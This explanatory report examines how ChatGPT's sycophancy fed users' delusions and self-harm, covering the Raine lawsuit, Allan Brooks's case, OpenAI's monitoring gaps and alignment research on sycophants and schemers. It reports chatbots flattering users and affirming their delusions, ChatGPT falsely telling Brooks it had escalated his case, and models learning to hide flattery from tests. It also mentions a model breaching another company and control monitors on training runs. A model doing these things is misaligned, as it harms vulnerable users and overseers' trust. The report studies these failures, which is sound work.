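OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It said such use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. The concern dated back to the staff's dispute over Replika, though the growth in such use may well have been recent.

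In its earlier statement, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let people choose between several default personalities. Offering a choice is reasonable for users who just find flattery annoying, but it does little to protect someone with a growing delusion, who may choose the personality that agrees with them most.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, which Mowshowitz considered the underlying problem. Adler told Goldman that a developer trying to train a model not to flatter may instead teach it to avoid only the flattery people would notice. The model would then do well on a test that looks only for obvious praise, while still agreeing with users in subtler ways. By the end of July, OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for independent verification, according to Georgetown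 Law.

Mowshowitz wanted the expert testers to have a veto, so that anyone who wanted to launch would have to persuade them first. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence goes some way towards this, since a tester's feeling that something is off would no longer be too subjective to count. But OpenAI did not specify in that promise which team or person would decide when the testers object and the users are happy, as on 25 April.

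## Why did OpenAI not notice users in crisis, and who did?

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and did not see how common the disturbing conversations were.

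OpenAI had software that scored messages for self-harm, but a score protects a user only if it changes the chatbot's reply or brings in a person to help. The death of Adam Raine provides the best public evidence on whether either happened.

### Adam Raine's flagged messages

Adam, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and loneliness, and then about thoughts of suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI for wrongful death.

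The *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) alleges that OpenAI's software analysed every message and image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline", and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

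According to the family, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT would refuse to provide the full text of a copyrighted book. The software rated the last image he uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, at 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and they don't show that any employee saw the scores. If they are roughly right, a reviewer who looked only at flags above 90% would still have come across Adam 23 times.

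The figures also suggest that a better system should have counted each user's flags per week. The family says that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The share of his messages that mentioned self-harm may therefore have changed little. Software that tracked this share could have missed the increase, but a weekly count would have shown a steep rise.

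In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It argued that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. Booth's *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (2025) reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted "selective portions"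 of the chats.

This answer mainly concerns the cause of his death. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it also makes Adam the kind of user that monitoring should find. And if ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, OpenAI's software detected the danger that often. Both sides' accounts therefore include signals that he was in danger, though they disagree about almost everything else. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI learned of these signals before he died. ChatGPT couldn't alert anyone itself, as eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* points out, so it could only keep telling him to find help.

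### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation gets longer, parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expresses intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

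One likely reason is that each reply has to fit the conversation so far. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls chatbots "improv machines" in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article from August 2025. After days of discussing a world-changing discovery, advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend would not fit.

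OpenAI's own tests also suggest that GPT-4o was less safe in longer conversations. The Raines cite the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, in which case length explains only part of the drop. Even so, a company that relied on the single-question score would have badly overestimated how safe its product was for someone who talked to it for hours.

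Classifiers that score one message at a time have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the earlier conversation. Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 100 and reacts at 80. A user's messages average 10 in the first week, 25 in the third and 40 in the sixth, but none reaches 80. The filter never reacts, although the average has quadrupled. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch this user, along with many people who are writing crime novels or discussing a sad film. Comparing the user's messages with their own messages from a month earlier would work better.

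Even that comparison would miss delusions if the software measured the wrong things. The categories the Raines list include self-harm, violence and sexual content. A message about a new theory of numbers would presumably score close to zero on all three, in both the first week and the third.

### Allan Brooks tries to report ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, the recruiter from near Toronto, began his conversation about numbers on 6 May 2025, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi. Over the next 21 days he spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT, writing about 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. He skipped meals, slept less and smoked more cannabis. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him.

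Sam Altman had said that OpenAI tries to cut off conversations that go down this kind of rabbit hole, or to suggest that the user think about something differently. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw no sign of either.

Another chatbot helped Brooks stop believing in his discoveries. He described them to Google's Gemini, which replied that the chance they were true was close to zero. But when the Times reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the ChatGPT conversation and asked for the next reply, both affirmed his breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. Gemini seems to have answered Brooks correctly because he presented the story all at once, without the messages that had built it up. Even a short excerpt of those messages was enough to change its answer.

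Brooks then tried to warn OpenAI, first through ChatGPT. It told him that it would escalate the conversation, and later that OpenAI had "marked [it] for human review as a high-severity incident". This was false, because ChatGPT cannot start a human review. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript and found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that it had not. Such false claims can keep users from alerting OpenAI, because those who believe it already has their report have little reason to send another.

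Brooks did send another report. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post that reprints parts of Adler's analysis, describes his exchange with OpenAI's customer support. He reported severe psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and warned that others might not be so lucky. After some automated messages, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. He replied that his report was not about personality settings and asked for it to go to the trust and safety or legal team. Support then explained that chatbots can make mistakes and encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down.

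Following that advice would have reduced his report to a rating of a single reply, which would not have shown that he had spent three weeks believing he had to save the world. An agent who seemed to be human eventually wrote that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards", so someone at the company did come to understand it. But support seems to have had no quick way to pass on a report of psychological harm, even when the customer named the team that should receive it.

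Adler also showed that OpenAI had the tools to detect the problem. He ran the transcript through classifiers that the company had developed with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed the user's uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

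These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison to users who were well. ChatGPT flattered many people that spring, so the classifiers might give their chats high scores too. OpenAI could easily have made the comparison, because its researchers had already run automated classifiers over the conversations of thousands of heavy users for their study with MIT. The researchers had a way to detect excessive agreement and the investigators had the job of searching conversations, but apparently nobody had asked the investigators to use the researchers' classifiers. This is some of the best evidence that neither team was responsible for catching these harms.

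### Who noticed first

Some warnings did reach the top of the company. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar". In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users.

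OpenAI has not said what Altman's colleagues found or recommended between March and June. The emails rule out the simple claim that nobody knew, but they don't show that anyone understood the danger and accepted it. A message from an enthusiastic user who claims to have discovered the secrets of the universe can look like the crank mail that famous executives often get. The real warning was the number of similar messages, which the leaders had noticed.

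Other people learned of similar cases that month. A woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the agency received seven such complaints about chatbots. In Quebec, a business coach named Etienne Brisson had a relative in hospital after a breakdown that involved a chatbot. At the end of March he launched a support group, the Human Line Project, according to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*.

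Brisson collected accounts through an online form, while others found each other on Reddit. Futurism reported early on that the form had more than 50 responses and the group chat had over two dozen active members. Later estimates of the membership range from about 200 (Michigan Public, 2026) to about 400 (The Hustle, *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*). Brooks became a moderator and then the project's first employee. The group doesn't claim to offer therapy, but its members say they have helped several people out of ongoing delusions.

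The group could see a pattern because it compared people's stories. A man whom the Pulitzer Center calls Jim had spent weeks wondering whether his psychotic episode was a freak result of his troubled past, until Brisson told him about hundreds of similar cases involving different chatbots. Relatives were important too, since a person in the middle of a delusion has no reason to report it. OpenAI had far more conversations than Brisson did, but it hadn't assigned anyone to compare them for this pattern.

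Reporters also began to receive letters and tips. In June 2025, the Times reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. According to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), he had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice until he asked it in May about the theory that we live in a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. It advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, and encouraged his ketamine use and isolation.

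Torres says that less than a week into this, a message urging him to get mental help appeared and quickly vanished. Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT explained it away. If he remembers correctly, a safeguard may have detected the danger before ChatGPT's next replies undermined the warning. The public evidence for this is his own account.

More cases followed in August. The Wall Street Journal covered an analysis of a large set of chats, which found that chatbots had reinforced similar delusions in many users. According to the Online Journalism Awards, a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, then tipped off a Journal reporter about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself after posting long conversations with ChatGPT online. The Times found Brooks through a comment he had left on Reddit. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had counted nearly 50 people who had mental health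 crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

### What a news story can establish

Press reports give their best evidence about what a chatbot wrote. Brooks gave the Times an export of his entire ChatGPT history, including more than 3,000 pages for this conversation alone, so the paper's account of what ChatGPT told him doesn't depend on his memory. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to summarise each day of the conversation and wrote code to check the statistics.

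The reports offer much weaker evidence about cause. The technology blogger John Gruber (2025) objected that the Torres story contained evidence that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, but none that it had caused them. Torres had raised the simulation theory himself, and Gruber thought his prescriptions suggested he was already unwell. Torres and his mother told the Times that he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality, and a prescription for anxiety is not evidence of psychosis. Still, Gruber is right that a single story can't show whether ChatGPT caused the delusions or only fed them.

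Even with a full transcript, experts disagreed about whether Brooks was psychotic. Vasan saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist he began seeing in July, after the delusion had ended, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks is now suing OpenAI (Milton 2026, *Man vs. Machine*), and the Times is suing it over copyright, so neither is a neutral source. The transcript is useful partly because readers don't have to rely on either's good faith.

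We also can't tell from a count of press cases how common the problem is. Among 800 million weekly users, reporters could find 50 people in crisis even if chatbots were harmless. But the number of users doesn't explain the transcripts in which ChatGPT keeps telling people who are losing touch with reality that they are brilliant. The Human Line Project's larger tally has the same limitation as the press count, because it includes only cases that people chose to send in. By March 2026, according to a Guardian report that Stephen quotes, the project had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospital admissions.

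Uncertainty about cause matters less for the narrower question of what OpenAI should have noticed. A company would want to know that its chatbot was advising an unstable man to change his medication, whether or not the chatbot had made him unstable.

### Should OpenAI have watched more closely?

The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, often because they believe nobody is listening. If they thought a stranger might read their messages or call the police, some would stop confiding in the chatbot and would not turn to a person instead. In August 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, although it could refer threats against other people.

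Calling the police can endanger the person in crisis. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 his father called the police, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Nolan writes that Taylor reportedly charged at them with a knife and they shot him dead. A call from a software company that has never met the person could easily end the same way.

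Doctors can sometimes hold patients against their will to protect them. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who co-wrote a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that society has decided this is acceptable. But doctors examine the patient first and answer to courts and professional bodies. It isn't obvious that a moderation team that has only read some messages should have similar powers.

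False alarms make this worse. Suppose software caught all 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and wrongly flagged only one in every 1,000 other users. Reviewers would receive about 2 million cases a week, including 800,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per case, OpenAI would need more than 8,000 full-time reviewers. Real software would probably be less accurate. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert quoted by eWeek, doubts that AI understands nuance well enough to recognise distress at all.

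These are good arguments against sending every flag to a reviewer, and better ones against sending it to the police, but they are less convincing as a defence of what OpenAI did. If the Raines are right, its software was already scoring every message, so the company was intruding on users' privacy without protecting them much. Reviewers could also have started with the most persistent cases, such as a 16-year-old with more than 20 flags a week.

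Most responses to a flag don't need a reviewer. Adler suggests nudging people to end a very long session and start a fresh one, and Brooks's experience with Gemini suggests this could help. The software could also make the model more cautious for the rest of a conversation. A healthy user flagged by mistake would then get only an unnecessary reminder or a slightly duller reply, so the company could tolerate many more mistakes than if each flag led to a phone call.

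OpenAI could also have measured the problem without identifying anyone. Its October 2025 estimates came from a statistical sample of conversations. With a similar sample in March, Altman would have known whether the strange emails came from a few eccentrics or a large group of people in trouble. Even a rough figure would have been hard to ignore.

Brooks identified himself to OpenAI, described the harm in detail, offered his transcripts and asked for the right team to read them. Concerns about privacy or false alarms therefore cannot explain how OpenAI treated him.

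## Did alignment researchers treat this as their problem?

Almost four years before Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI, alignment researchers predicted that AI models would learn to flatter people. But they worried much more about what flattery might conceal than about what it might do to the person receiving it.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Ajeya Cotra made the prediction in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), which asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't check references and has to judge the candidates by how they behave in a trial. Three kinds of candidate can all do well in the trial: saints, who want to help; schemers, who want the company for their own purposes; and sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term.

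The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the trial stands for the training. If people reward a model for work they approve of, it may learn to do good work or it may just learn to win approval. Cotra's example is a financial adviser model that earns approval by making its customers money. It might put them into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent until the schemes collapse. Developers would probably notice some of these failures and penalise them, but the model might respond by hiding them better.

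OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings as a reward fits this account closely, but the harm is different. In Cotra's examples, flattery hides bad work, so the customer loses savings and the child loses the company. In Brooks's case, the problem was ChatGPT's agreement itself. A developer who heeded Cotra's warning might have checked whether a model's reports were true without checking how they affected the person reading them.

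Some researchers set sycophants aside. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later joined Anthropic, retells the story in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* and says he is "concerned primarily with the schemers". His focus is understandable, because people can detect a sycophant by asking its opinion of a bad poem, while a schemer could behave perfectly in every test and do its damage only once nobody could stop it.

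Anthropic's researchers did roughly that in 2022. They gave models short biographies of invented users, such as a liberal or a conservative, and asked political questions. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would presumably want, and training on human feedback didn't remove this tendency. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots and found that the chatbots praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. The researchers traced this partly to the raters' preferences described earlier.

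Both studies treated sycophancy mainly as a fault in training on human approval that might become dangerous when models do work people can't check. Neither followed a user over weeks. That was a sensible way to study the fault, and the results were public long before OpenAI released its April 2025 update without requiring a sycophancy test, so ignorance of the cause explains little of what went wrong. But researchers hadn't established that a flattering model could seriously harm someone, and a product team might have listened to that finding.

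### What OpenAI counted as severe harm

Large developers also have frontier-risk policies, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI published a new version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, ten days before the flattering update. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI adds a capability to this list only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

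| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How chatbot delusions compare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI to severe harm | Reasonably clear for one user, unproven for thousands |
| Measurable | Tests of a capability that closely track the potential for harm | Sycophancy tests exist, but nobody has shown that they predict harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or the economic equivalent | Unknown |
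| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't bring about in 2021, at that scale or cost | Arguable, since delusions are old but tireless agreement is cheap and new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Mostly not met, since harm builds up over weeks and a developer can change the chatbot |

The harm may be large enough to qualify under the policy. After writing the policy, OpenAI estimated that 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT had gravely worsened the condition of 1% of them, that would be 5,600 people, though nobody knows whether the true figure is close to that. The last criterion is a bigger obstacle, because it fits an attack much better than a harm that accumulates one user at a time.

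The policy's safeguards have a similar limit. OpenAI divides them into defences against malicious users and defences against a misaligned model, and the signs of misalignment it mentions are deception and scheming. Harm to a lonely user from an affectionate chatbot does not fit either category well.

The April update probably didn't fall under the policy. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already cleared, the new version ordinarily needs no further safeguards unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler complained about this when the policy came out, writing that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He had a point, but restoring the tests of fine-tuned models would not have helped here, because they measure skills such as planning a biological attack, and a model can become far more flattering without getting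 better at that.

Critics objected more to the removal of persuasion, which had been one of four tracked risks in the first version, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI now said persuasion did not fit its criteria and would be handled through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. It added that it was still studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he reports giving OpenAI's reasoning to its own model o3 and getting back a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a subject for research.

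The old rule probably would not have stopped the update either. Its critical threshold was a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. GPT-4o fell far short of that, persuading a small minority of users, some of them ill or exhausted, of things that many of them already half believed. The stronger reason for keeping persuasion in the rule is that somebody would have had to continue measuring how ChatGPT influenced people and report the results to those who approved releases.

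### The rules since then

In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Its threshold is much lower and includes a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations might not count as a single incident, unless the incident is the release of a faulty model.

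The companion policy also covers "harmful manipulation", but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Possible safety incidents can now reach OpenAI's response teams through support tickets, which could help someone like Brooks, though the policy doesn't specify whether a user's delusion would count as a safety incident.

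The main policy was still the April 2025 version on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the first model to reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the policy, but it does not seem to have published the new version yet. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to Astra's hacking skills and a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, not to psychological harm.

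Constantin also reports that OpenAI monitors for a danger it takes this seriously with new software that checks every token, or fragment of text, its most capable models process in certain training runs. The software is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. Brooks's delusion, by contrast, lasted three weeks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because monitoring a model in training raises none of the privacy problems of monitoring customers, but it gives an idea of how much more closely OpenAI watches for a risk that is on the list.

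### Tim Hua's simulated patients

In August 2025 Tim Hua, a researcher with computing support from the alignment training programme MATS, tested how chatbots treat people who are losing touch with reality. The side project took him ten days and cost about $100.

Hua had xAI's Grok-4 play nine users whose symptoms got steadily worse. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had both refused to play a deluded user. One of the simulated users was Jessica, a recently divorced data analyst who begins by asking about prime numbers in nature. She comes to believe that primes explain everything from evolution to the stock market, and eventually sells her house to pay for a YouTube channel about it. Each simulated user sent 12 messages to each of eleven models.

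Grok-4 also did the grading. It scored how firmly the tested model pushed back, from 0 to 2, and how far it confirmed the delusion, from 0 for a flat denial to 4 for urging the user on, and noted whether the model recommended professional help. It then rated the replies from 1 to 5 on nine criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn from a manual on therapy for psychosis, such as whether the reply dealt with the user's distress before the details of the belief.

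DeepSeek-V3 did worst by a wide margin. It encouraged one user's plan to jump off a mountain to test whether the world was a simulation. GPT-4o pushed back about as little as DeepSeek-V3 on average, but it began to resist towards the end, as users became more self-destructive. GPT-5 did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro told users they weren't crazy in almost a fifth of its replies and promised Jessica its complete support, though it objected when she wanted to sell the house. Kimi K2 rejected delusions most bluntly. It scored high for pushback, but the manual advises therapists to talk to patients differently.

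Hua warned readers that he is not a psychiatrist and had not done enough to draw general conclusions. More serious weaknesses are that twelve messages are very few compared with the thousands in real cases and that, as one reader pointed out, Grok's characters wrote long, perfectly spelled messages, while real users in these conversations often just type "yes".

The choice of character also affected the ranking. Claude 4 Sonnet did well in Hua's test but badly in Spiral-Bench, a similar test whose simulated users are eager and curious. Hua guesses that Claude was responding to the visible stress of his characters, who were dealing with divorces and lost jobs. If he is right, a model may look safe because it recognises distress, yet still encourage delusions in a user who seems cheerful.

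Hua's test was rough, and any large developer could easily have afforded it, but it exposed large differences between models. Later work with real chat histories also found GPT-4o much worse than a newer OpenAI model. Hua's results don't measure how often chatbots harm people. He recommended that developers run longer simulated conversations and hire psychiatrists.

### Does a gentler chatbot learn to manipulate?

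Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, praised the experiment but objected to the therapy manual. A therapist may avoid contradicting a deluded patient and use open questions to lead them towards doubt. Yudkowsky did not want developers to train a general-purpose model to do that. He argued that a model that can move people towards its own view without their noticing has learned to manipulate them, and the same model may be advising scientists or working on alignment. He would rather developers train it to blurt out that the user is wrong. He thought therapist models, if they should exist at all, should be separate from general-purpose ones.

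Hua agreed about separate models but thought the danger was small. He argued that training on human feedback already teaches a model to adapt to whoever is talking, and that a few guidelines for responding to psychotic users would add little. Yudkowsky replied that adding them would still make things worse at the margin.

Some evidence supports Yudkowsky's worry that such training would spill over into other subjects. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models only to sound warmer, the models also became less accurate about trivia and medicine. But a chatbot can be gentle without hiding its disagreement. In one of Hua's conversations, a grieving user believed they were fighting a war over the weather. GPT-5 told them there was no known way for intentions to affect the atmosphere, refused to help build a device, and offered to keep a daily forecast with them. Therapists' methods seem safe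 to borrow when they change how a chatbot disagrees, but much less safe when they let it hide that it disagrees.

Another reader feared that developers would overcorrect, and that chatbots would start treating novelists and eccentrics as if they were mentally ill. That would be a real harm, and Hua's test could not have detected it because none of his nine characters was mentally well.

### Was this an alignment failure?

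This was an alignment problem in the plain sense, at least at OpenAI, which instructed ChatGPT in its Model Spec not to flatter but trained a model that did. Adler made this point within days of the April update. Hua calls the subject "a present-day alignment problem", and Yudkowsky suspects that sycophancy and what he calls AI-induced insanity follow directly from training on human responses. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view, since it later put Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on responses to distressed users, on its alignment team.

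A large part of alignment research is getting a model to follow the stated rule when the reward favors breaking it. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT and return to it, and they did, but a developer can also want something incompatible with that. The model's behavior can therefore be an alignment problem even if it was exactly what OpenAI rewarded.

The description fits companion apps less well. Character.AI wanted its characters to seem alive and its users to grow attached to them. When a teenager fell in love with one, the model was arguably doing what its developer intended. Aligning a model more closely with such a company's wishes could make the harm worse, so alignment research alone can't solve the problem.

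### Should catastrophe come first?

OpenAI takes this view openly in its policy. It set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and left smaller harms to its other safety work. Hua partly agrees. He wants more people to test chatbots in this way, but says they needn't be the researchers motivated by the risk of human extinction. He describes his own project as a small diversion.

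The events of 2026 have strengthened this position. OpenAI's models broke into another company, and Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. If only a few hundred people in the world can do useful work on controlling such models, there is a good case for letting them concentrate on that work.

However, that argument is about how scarce researchers should spend their time, and it can't excuse a company with hundreds of millions of users for assigning nobody to the job. Testing for delusions doesn't require rare talent, as Hua's ten days of work suggest. OpenAI's reasoning also depends on the rest of its safety work catching the risks that fall below its threshold, which it failed to do in April 2025.

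### Can the labs fix the models they have?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that future AI will largely be a scaled-up version of today's, so lessons from current models should carry over. He doubts that methods which show no sign of working now will work later. Barak was writing about AI safety in general, but sycophancy is an obvious case to apply his argument to. Researchers had predicted it, measured it and partly explained it before it did much damage, and the model did not conceal it.

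OpenAI did badly on this test in April 2025. It has done better since, and its newer models show lower rates of delusion-related behaviour. The failure is more informative than the recovery. If a company releases a model with a well-studied fault that its own staff had noticed, there is reason to doubt that it would act on subtler evidence of something worse. Fixing a sycophantic model is little evidence that the company could fix a scheming one. Users complained about the April update within a day, but a model that was deliberately deceiving its developers would try to hide the problem from everyone. Cotra reports that pessimists about alignment expect very few chances to practise on that problem.

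### Does the field neglect everyday harm?

The charge is too broad if it means that safety researchers think only about human extinction. Tech Policy Press's *From doomsday to due diligence*, which calls for a broader mandate for AI safety, describes a survey of published research in which only a very small fraction of papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Roughly two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce some risk. People worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly because it could also cover things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, according to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a researcher who shares that worry.

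But the everyday research in that survey centred on engineering and cybersecurity. Neither covers a user's state of mind, so a field can do plenty of practical work and still miss it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the boundaries researchers draw around a discipline influence matters such as who gets funding.

The narrower charge, that the field neglected this particular harm, is better supported. An editor of the forum where Hua published his results called such experiments "surprisingly underdone, and pretty easy to do". Much of the early work came from people acting on their own initiative. Hua did his on the side, and Adler had already left OpenAI when he worked through Brooks's million-word conversation for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Zachary Bergson, the clinical psychologist who later led the study of Vanderbilt's patient records, replied to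 Hua that he treated people with psychosis and had wanted to work on the problem for months, but wasn't sure how to get involved.

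## What did mental-health experts contribute, and when?

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots could generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. At the time, he had only a gut feeling from trying chatbots himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He later led the Danish review of case notes.

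*ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises Østergaard's argument. A chatbot seems alive, yet the user knows it is a machine, and this tension could set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard knew of no verified cases, so he gave hypothetical examples. One imagined patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. Another had worked out a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. Allan Brooks came to believe something similar two years later.

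In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues published evidence that raters' preferences make chatbots sycophantic. Østergaard had identified the people at risk, and the alignment researchers had found much of the mechanism. But the two papers appeared in different fields, and Østergaard connected his concern with the sycophancy research in a second editorial in August 2025. By then he was receiving emails from users and their relatives about real cases. His first editorial had about 100 views in May 2025 and more than 1,300 in June, when The New York Times reported on Eugene Torres.

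Østergaard had addressed his warning to clinicians and urged them to learn about chatbots so that they could recognise related symptoms. Nobody was responsible for passing the warning on to a developer. A British doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme, and staff there look for patterns across reports. A psychiatrist who suspected that a chatbot had harmed a patient could write a journal article or contact customer support, which had done little to help Brooks.

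Østergaard's editorial proposed a hypothesis but reported no patients, so a product manager who read it could reasonably have decided not to delay a release. Checking a sample of conversations for the kinds of belief he described would still have been worthwhile. Psychiatry was also slow to follow up. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) observe that their field had concentrated on chatbots built for therapy, even though people with mental illness were going to use general-purpose chatbots every day.

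### Is "AI psychosis" a separate condition?

Once cases appeared, clinicians disagreed about what to call them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported cases with the symptoms of psychosis in the two main diagnostic manuals.

| Symptom | Usual meaning | Reported chatbot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not change | The most common feature, often about a sentient AI, special knowledge or romance |
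| Hallucinations | Perceptions with no outside source | Rare, though some users attribute a voice or intention to text on the screen |
| Disorganised thinking | Speech that loses its thread | Not prominent, though some users write long, rambling texts with the chatbot |
| Negative symptoms | Less emotion, motivation and interest in company | Withdrawal from people, but intense involvement with the chatbot |
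| Passivity | Thoughts or actions that seem imposed from outside | Users willingly hand over decisions to the chatbot |

Au Yeung and colleagues think delusions predominate because language models are good at influencing beliefs and can help a user build on them. This is plausible, because a chatbot can elaborate a belief but can't make someone hear voices. The pattern may also partly reflect which cases become known, since a person whose thinking is badly disorganised may struggle to keep up a long conversation or describe it to a reporter.

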